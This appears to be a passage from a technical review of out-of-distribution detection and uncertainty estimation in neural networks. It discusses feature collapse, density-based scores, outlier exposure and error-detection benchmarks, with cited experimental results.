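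The defenders also argue that the right measure depends on the loss that matters for the task. The results of Fishkov and colleagues partly support this, since disagreement was best for detecting foreign inputs and total uncertainty was best for withholding predictions. For numerical targets, whether an "epistemic share" is meaningful can even depend on the loss. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the aleatoric part under log loss is an entropy of −0.88 nats in metres and 3.72 nats in centimetres. An epistemic part of 0.5 nats is the same in both units. The epistemic share is therefore 12% in centimetres but has no sensible value in metres, where the total is negative. Either component still ranks inputs the same way in both units.

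## Confident errors and false alarms

A method that flags unreliable predictions can miss a wrong prediction or flag a correct one. Both can happen even if the rule that links inputs to labels has not changed. The table shows three cases for a classifier whose only classes are airplane, cat and truck.

| Input | Data-side score | Target-side score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog that the network represents like a cat | low | low | a confident error passes |
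| A cat sitting in a truck, a common scene in the training data | low | high | an alarm about a shift would be false |
| An overexposed photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | high | low | an alarm about an error would be false |

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a small residual network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. It then gave dogs almost the same features as cats, a failure called feature collapse, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The target-side score can't help either, because the network computes its class probabilities from the same features. In a companion test, a network that knew only cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

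To estimate how much a better score could improve detection, the paper trains an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both ImageNet and OOD images. No real detector has such labels for OOD images. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on new images, the paper counts the remaining 0.10, or 10%, as irreducible error. The largest network tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, learned its features from internet-scale data, but its irreducible error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

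The oracle is linear, so "irreducible" is too strong a word. If the normal features clustered around a point and the foreign ones formed a ring around them, the oracle's AUROC would be about 0.5, but distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The oracle is still a useful benchmark, but distance-based scores can exceed its AUROC.

Even when the features separate the two groups, detection depends on which directions the detector uses. The paper recomputed Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32 to 256 principal components of the combined normal and foreign features, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the transformers it removed nearly all of the error that the oracle had shown to be avoidable. But the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and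 on species photographs from iNaturalist, so choosing the right components requires examples of the foreign inputs.

The same gap appears in text and scanned documents. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, compared detectors with a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples. Across 19 settings, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. In one of the hardest settings, the language model RoBERTa learned to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and the OOD topic was Macintosh hardware. The detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

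A flawed benchmark can also cause a low AUROC. On one document test, Balachandran's detector scored 0.326, far worse than chance. The test counted office memos as a foreign class, but the model had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The dog experiment doesn't have this flaw, because that network never trained on dogs.

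Features can miss differences within known classes too. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find prostate tumours in stained tissue and in infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared images seem to contain more information, because a network could translate them into stained images more reliably than it could translate stained images into infrared ones. Yet test accuracy was lower with infrared images (76.4%) than with stained ones (83.9%). The infrared network relied mostly on colour, meaning the spectrum, much less on shape and hardly at all on texture. When Oh and colleagues reduced each infrared image to a single spectrum and retrained the network, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

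Oh and colleagues then tested 11 epistemic scores, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance. They rejected the most uncertain inputs and measured the calibration of the remaining predictions. Every score did worse with the infrared network. They think this is because unusual tissue often differs in the shape of its glands, which barely affects the infrared features. This is plausible, but the test did not separate this cause from the network's other weaknesses.

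Ordinary ImageNet networks often make confident predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 14 networks on three OOD sets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the highest class probability and over 60% for each of three other scores computed from the network's outputs, so all four scores accepted most OOD images. On striped textures, they were close to chance. Deliberately altered inputs can also lower the reported uncertainty, as Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*.

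### Familiar inputs with ambiguous labels

A classifier's probabilities express *label uncertainty*, which is doubt about which known class is correct. *OOD uncertainty* is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor can have high label uncertainty and no OOD uncertainty. Both objects are ImageNet classes, but ImageNet gives each image only one label, so it is reasonable for a network to assign 45% to each class.

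*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested how often scores fail to separate ambiguous images from out-of-distribution ones, using human annotations that list every valid label for an image. Networks were much less certain about images with several valid labels than about other ImageNet images. When the test compared only the images with several valid labels to ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6.

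Ambiguous normal images can cause an uncertainty threshold to miss foreign images. Suppose 10% of normal images are ambiguous and all of them have higher uncertainty than the rest. A threshold that flags 5% of normal images then falls in the middle of the ambiguous group. It flags a foreign image only if that image has higher uncertainty than half of the ambiguous images, so it misses a dog that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

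The target-side score is working as intended here, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence of a shift. A data-side score should stay low if the training data contain many similar scenes. Letting the model return both labels solves the problem.

### Unfamiliar inputs predicted correctly

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give the opposite example. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and measured a residual network's accuracy.

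| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

On a test set with equal numbers of original images and images brightened by a factor of 2, a perfect shift detector would flag every brightened image and no original. Predictions would be correct on 80% of the flagged images, and the detector would miss the errors on the original images, which are about a quarter of all errors. At a factor of 4, the same detector would look much better because predictions would be wrong on 62% of the flagged images, even though it detects the shift perfectly in both cases.

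*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also reports a language result that may involve confident errors. It tests BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) treated as OOD, all four output-based scores had an FPR@95 of 95 to 96%, where a random score would give 95%. BART's confidence therefore didn't identify which dataset a pair came from. This doesn't show that BART makes confident errors, because SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels. BART may well be right about many of the captions, and its confidence in those answers would then be appropriate.

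The paper's second language test used QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset and has a different task. The main text reports an FPR@95 above 92% on QNLI, but the appendix table gives 83 to 88%. At either rate, thresholding the scores accepts most of the out-of-domain pairs.

### Why low density is not evidence of a shift

A model of the training density avoids the classifier's blind spots, but it can't determine on its own whether an input is more likely to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to the density ratio between OOD and training inputs, and the training density is only the denominator. In the paper's example, training inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1), so the ratio is exp(2x − 2). At x = −3 the ratio is about 0.0003, so this input is strong evidence against the shift even though its training density is low.

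A detector that uses the exact training density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by x itself, as the density ratio does, gives 0.921. The paper makes the same point by modelling the training data as N(μ,1). The best fit is μ = 0, but detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, where the model fits the training data very badly but ranks inputs by x. Ranking by x works only because the shift is to the right. If OOD inputs followed N(−2,1), its AUROC would be 0.079, while the detector based on the true density would still reach 0.855. The density score is therefore the safer choice when nothing is known about the shift.

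Density also depends on how we measure the input. If we replace each x with its percentile in the training distribution, the training density becomes 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so it can't rank inputs. The density ratio at each input doesn't change.

The level of detail at which the data is categorized also matters. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that faithfully reproduces these frequencies gives every dog a lower probability than any cat, and this difference doesn't help someone who wants to detect cars.

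Better density models can therefore be worse detectors. The paper describes fitting one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replacing their shared covariance with the identity matrix. This worsened the fit to normal data but steadily raised the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with its training loss used as the detection score, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

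Density is still useful as a data-side score, because a poorly covered input deserves caution whether or not anything has shifted. But evidence of a shift requires deployment inputs, or at least an assumption about them.

### Why epistemic uncertainty shrinks

Many researchers use epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs because it should increase with distance from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this uncertainty also shrinks as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs are still just as far from the training distribution. It tested this with a Bayesian linear layer on top of fixed features from an ImageNet network, trained to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the plausible parameter settings drew closer together, and OOD detection performance fell toward that of a single ordinary network.

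A straight-line model has the same problem. Let y = θx plus noise with variance 1, with N training inputs from N(0,1) and a flat prior on θ. The posterior variance of θ is about 1/N, so the epistemic variance at x = 10 is about 100/N. It falls from 1 with 100 training points to 0.01 with 10,000, although x = 10 is still ten standard deviations from the mean. The small variance is correct if the relation is a straight line, because the data then determine the answer at x = 10. But if the relation bends between the data and x = 10, the prediction is wrong and the variance is still small.

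The paper's argument doesn't apply to every model, because in some models even unlimited distant data leave the prediction uncertain. In the Gaussian process with bandwidth 1 discussed earlier, unlimited observations at 0 would lower the variance at a distance of 3 only from 1 to 0.9999. The shrinkage in the paper's argument comes from the linear layer's assumptions about extrapolation.

### Proposed repairs

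**Combined scores.** The simplest fix is to add a feature-based score to an output-based one. The paper normalised and summed Mahalanobis distance and the highest class probability. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established method that also combines features and outputs, was similarly inconsistent. A combination can help only if at least one of its parts responds to the input, and neither responds to the dog. Combined scores for detecting errors have also had mixed results. Detavernier and De Bock's combined ranking had no clear advantage over uncertainty alone when the uncertainty score was an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty.

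**Training on outliers.** *Outlier exposure* adds foreign images to the training set and rewards the network for being unsure about them. With K classes, it minimises

average of −ln p(y|x) over training examples + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_c ln p(c|x′) over outliers x′.

The second term is lowest when all classes are equally probable. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.15 for one that gives 91% to a single class and 1% to each of the others.

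The paper's network was trained on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and a separate set of images as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unknown classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell on normal images and dropped by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for a broad range of unusual images, including some it could otherwise have classified. A team that expects new cameras more often than new classes would be worse off with this training.

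Another option is to add an "anything else" class and train it on foreign examples. In the paper's experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "anything else" examples were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but it did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class suits applications with predictable foreign inputs, such as a sorting machine that regularly receives the same few kinds of rubbish, but offers little protection against unexpected ones.

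Larger networks trained on more data detect out-of-distribution images better. FPR@95 is the share of these images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. On ImageNet-OOD, with the highest class probability as the score, it fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2. With the largest logit as the score, it fell from 80.4% to 44.8%. Unlike outlier exposure, scaling up brought no measured loss of accuracy, but almost half of the out-of-distribution images were still accepted.

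Part of the benefit of scale can come from having seen the test classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some networks train on before they specialise in the 1,000 standard classes. The AUROC of those networks jumped suddenly, while their accuracy hardly changed. Having already seen most kinds of object is an advantage in practice, but such a result overstates how well the network will recognise something new to it.

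### Flagging errors instead of shifts

Guérin and colleagues argue that users want to know when the model is wrong rather than when the input is unusual. They propose counting an input as normal if the model gets it right and judging every monitor by the errors it catches. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) similarly defines OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under either definition, the correctly labelled overexposed cat should no longer be flagged.

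Flagging errors and flagging unfamiliar inputs are equivalent for inputs from unknown classes, because every prediction on them is wrong. The two goals differ for shifted inputs of known classes, which the model may still classify correctly. Flagging errors is usually the better goal there, but an error-based test counts a warning about a lucky guess as a false alarm. For example, a two-class model that guesses at random on unreadable images is right half the time. Someone deciding which data to collect next also needs to know about unfamiliar inputs, including those the model handles well.

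Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 OOD sets with two network designs. The sets contained unknown classes, altered images such as blurred ones, and adversarial attacks. Good results on OOD detection gave a false impression of safety, and the monitor that was best at detecting OOD inputs was not always the best at detecting the network's errors. Leaving misclassified examples out of the data used to fit the monitors improved them.

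Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, built the first broad benchmark of error detection under many kinds of shift. It covers microscope images from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, unseen subtypes of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption, and new classes. Measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve, the highest class probability was the best confidence score overall, ahead of dropout and several methods designed to detect failures. Later work has mostly agreed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate scores rarely detected errors better in careful evaluations, and that feature-based scores are aimed more at OOD inputs.

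The ranking of methods changes with the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four image datasets. Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding errors on ordinary test images. With convolutional networks, scores based on raw logits did best on OOD images similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar. With transformers, the best OOD scores mostly measured how poorly the features could be reconstructed from a few main directions.

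The softmax function uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 give the same 99.3% confidence as logits of 3 and −2. A foreign image often produces small logits, so their size contains information about familiarity that the probabilities lack. For an ordinary image, the difference between the top two logits matters more than their size.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use the geometry of a new network's training features, without any OOD data, to predict which scores would suit it. For one type of convolutional network, the gap to the best possible choice was 55 to 80% smaller for the best score on the predicted shortlist than for the strongest fixed score. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one.

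Li and colleagues scored both kinds of failure together, counting every accepted foreign image as an error. The table gives the percentage of accepted predictions that were errors, averaged over all possible thresholds. The share of foreign images affects these figures, so only values in the same column are comparable.

| Score | CIFAR-100, similar OOD | CIFAR-100, distant OOD | ImageNet, similar OOD | ImageNet, distant OOD |
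|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 20.3 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.0 | 46.5 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 22.1 | 34.7 | 26.1 | 10.3 |
| Probability and Mahalanobis | 20.2 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| Probability and neighbours | 19.7 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 7.9 |

The highest class probability beat both feature-based scores in three of the four columns. Adding a second score with its own threshold helped most with distant OOD images and very little with similar ones on CIFAR-100.

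The last two rows are optimistic because the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data at each coverage. Under that rule, a pair can't do worse than a single threshold. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer check, choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data and testing them with handwritten digits instead. The F1 score was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with an OOD score alone and 26.0 with both. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9 with both. Using both scores therefore raised F1 by 1.1 points over the OOD score alone, but choosing the thresholds on different foreign data lowered it by 5.9 points.

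Even a score chosen for finding errors can miss most of them under a real shift. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tests malware classifiers on software that changes from month to month. On one dataset, the 400 most uncertain samples each month contained, on average, no more than a third of that month's errors, whichever confidence score was used. In nine of 16 comparisons, withholding uncertain predictions removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. The best malware detector was not the best at ranking its own errors, so a team that selects a model by accuracy alone may get one that is worse at flagging its errors.
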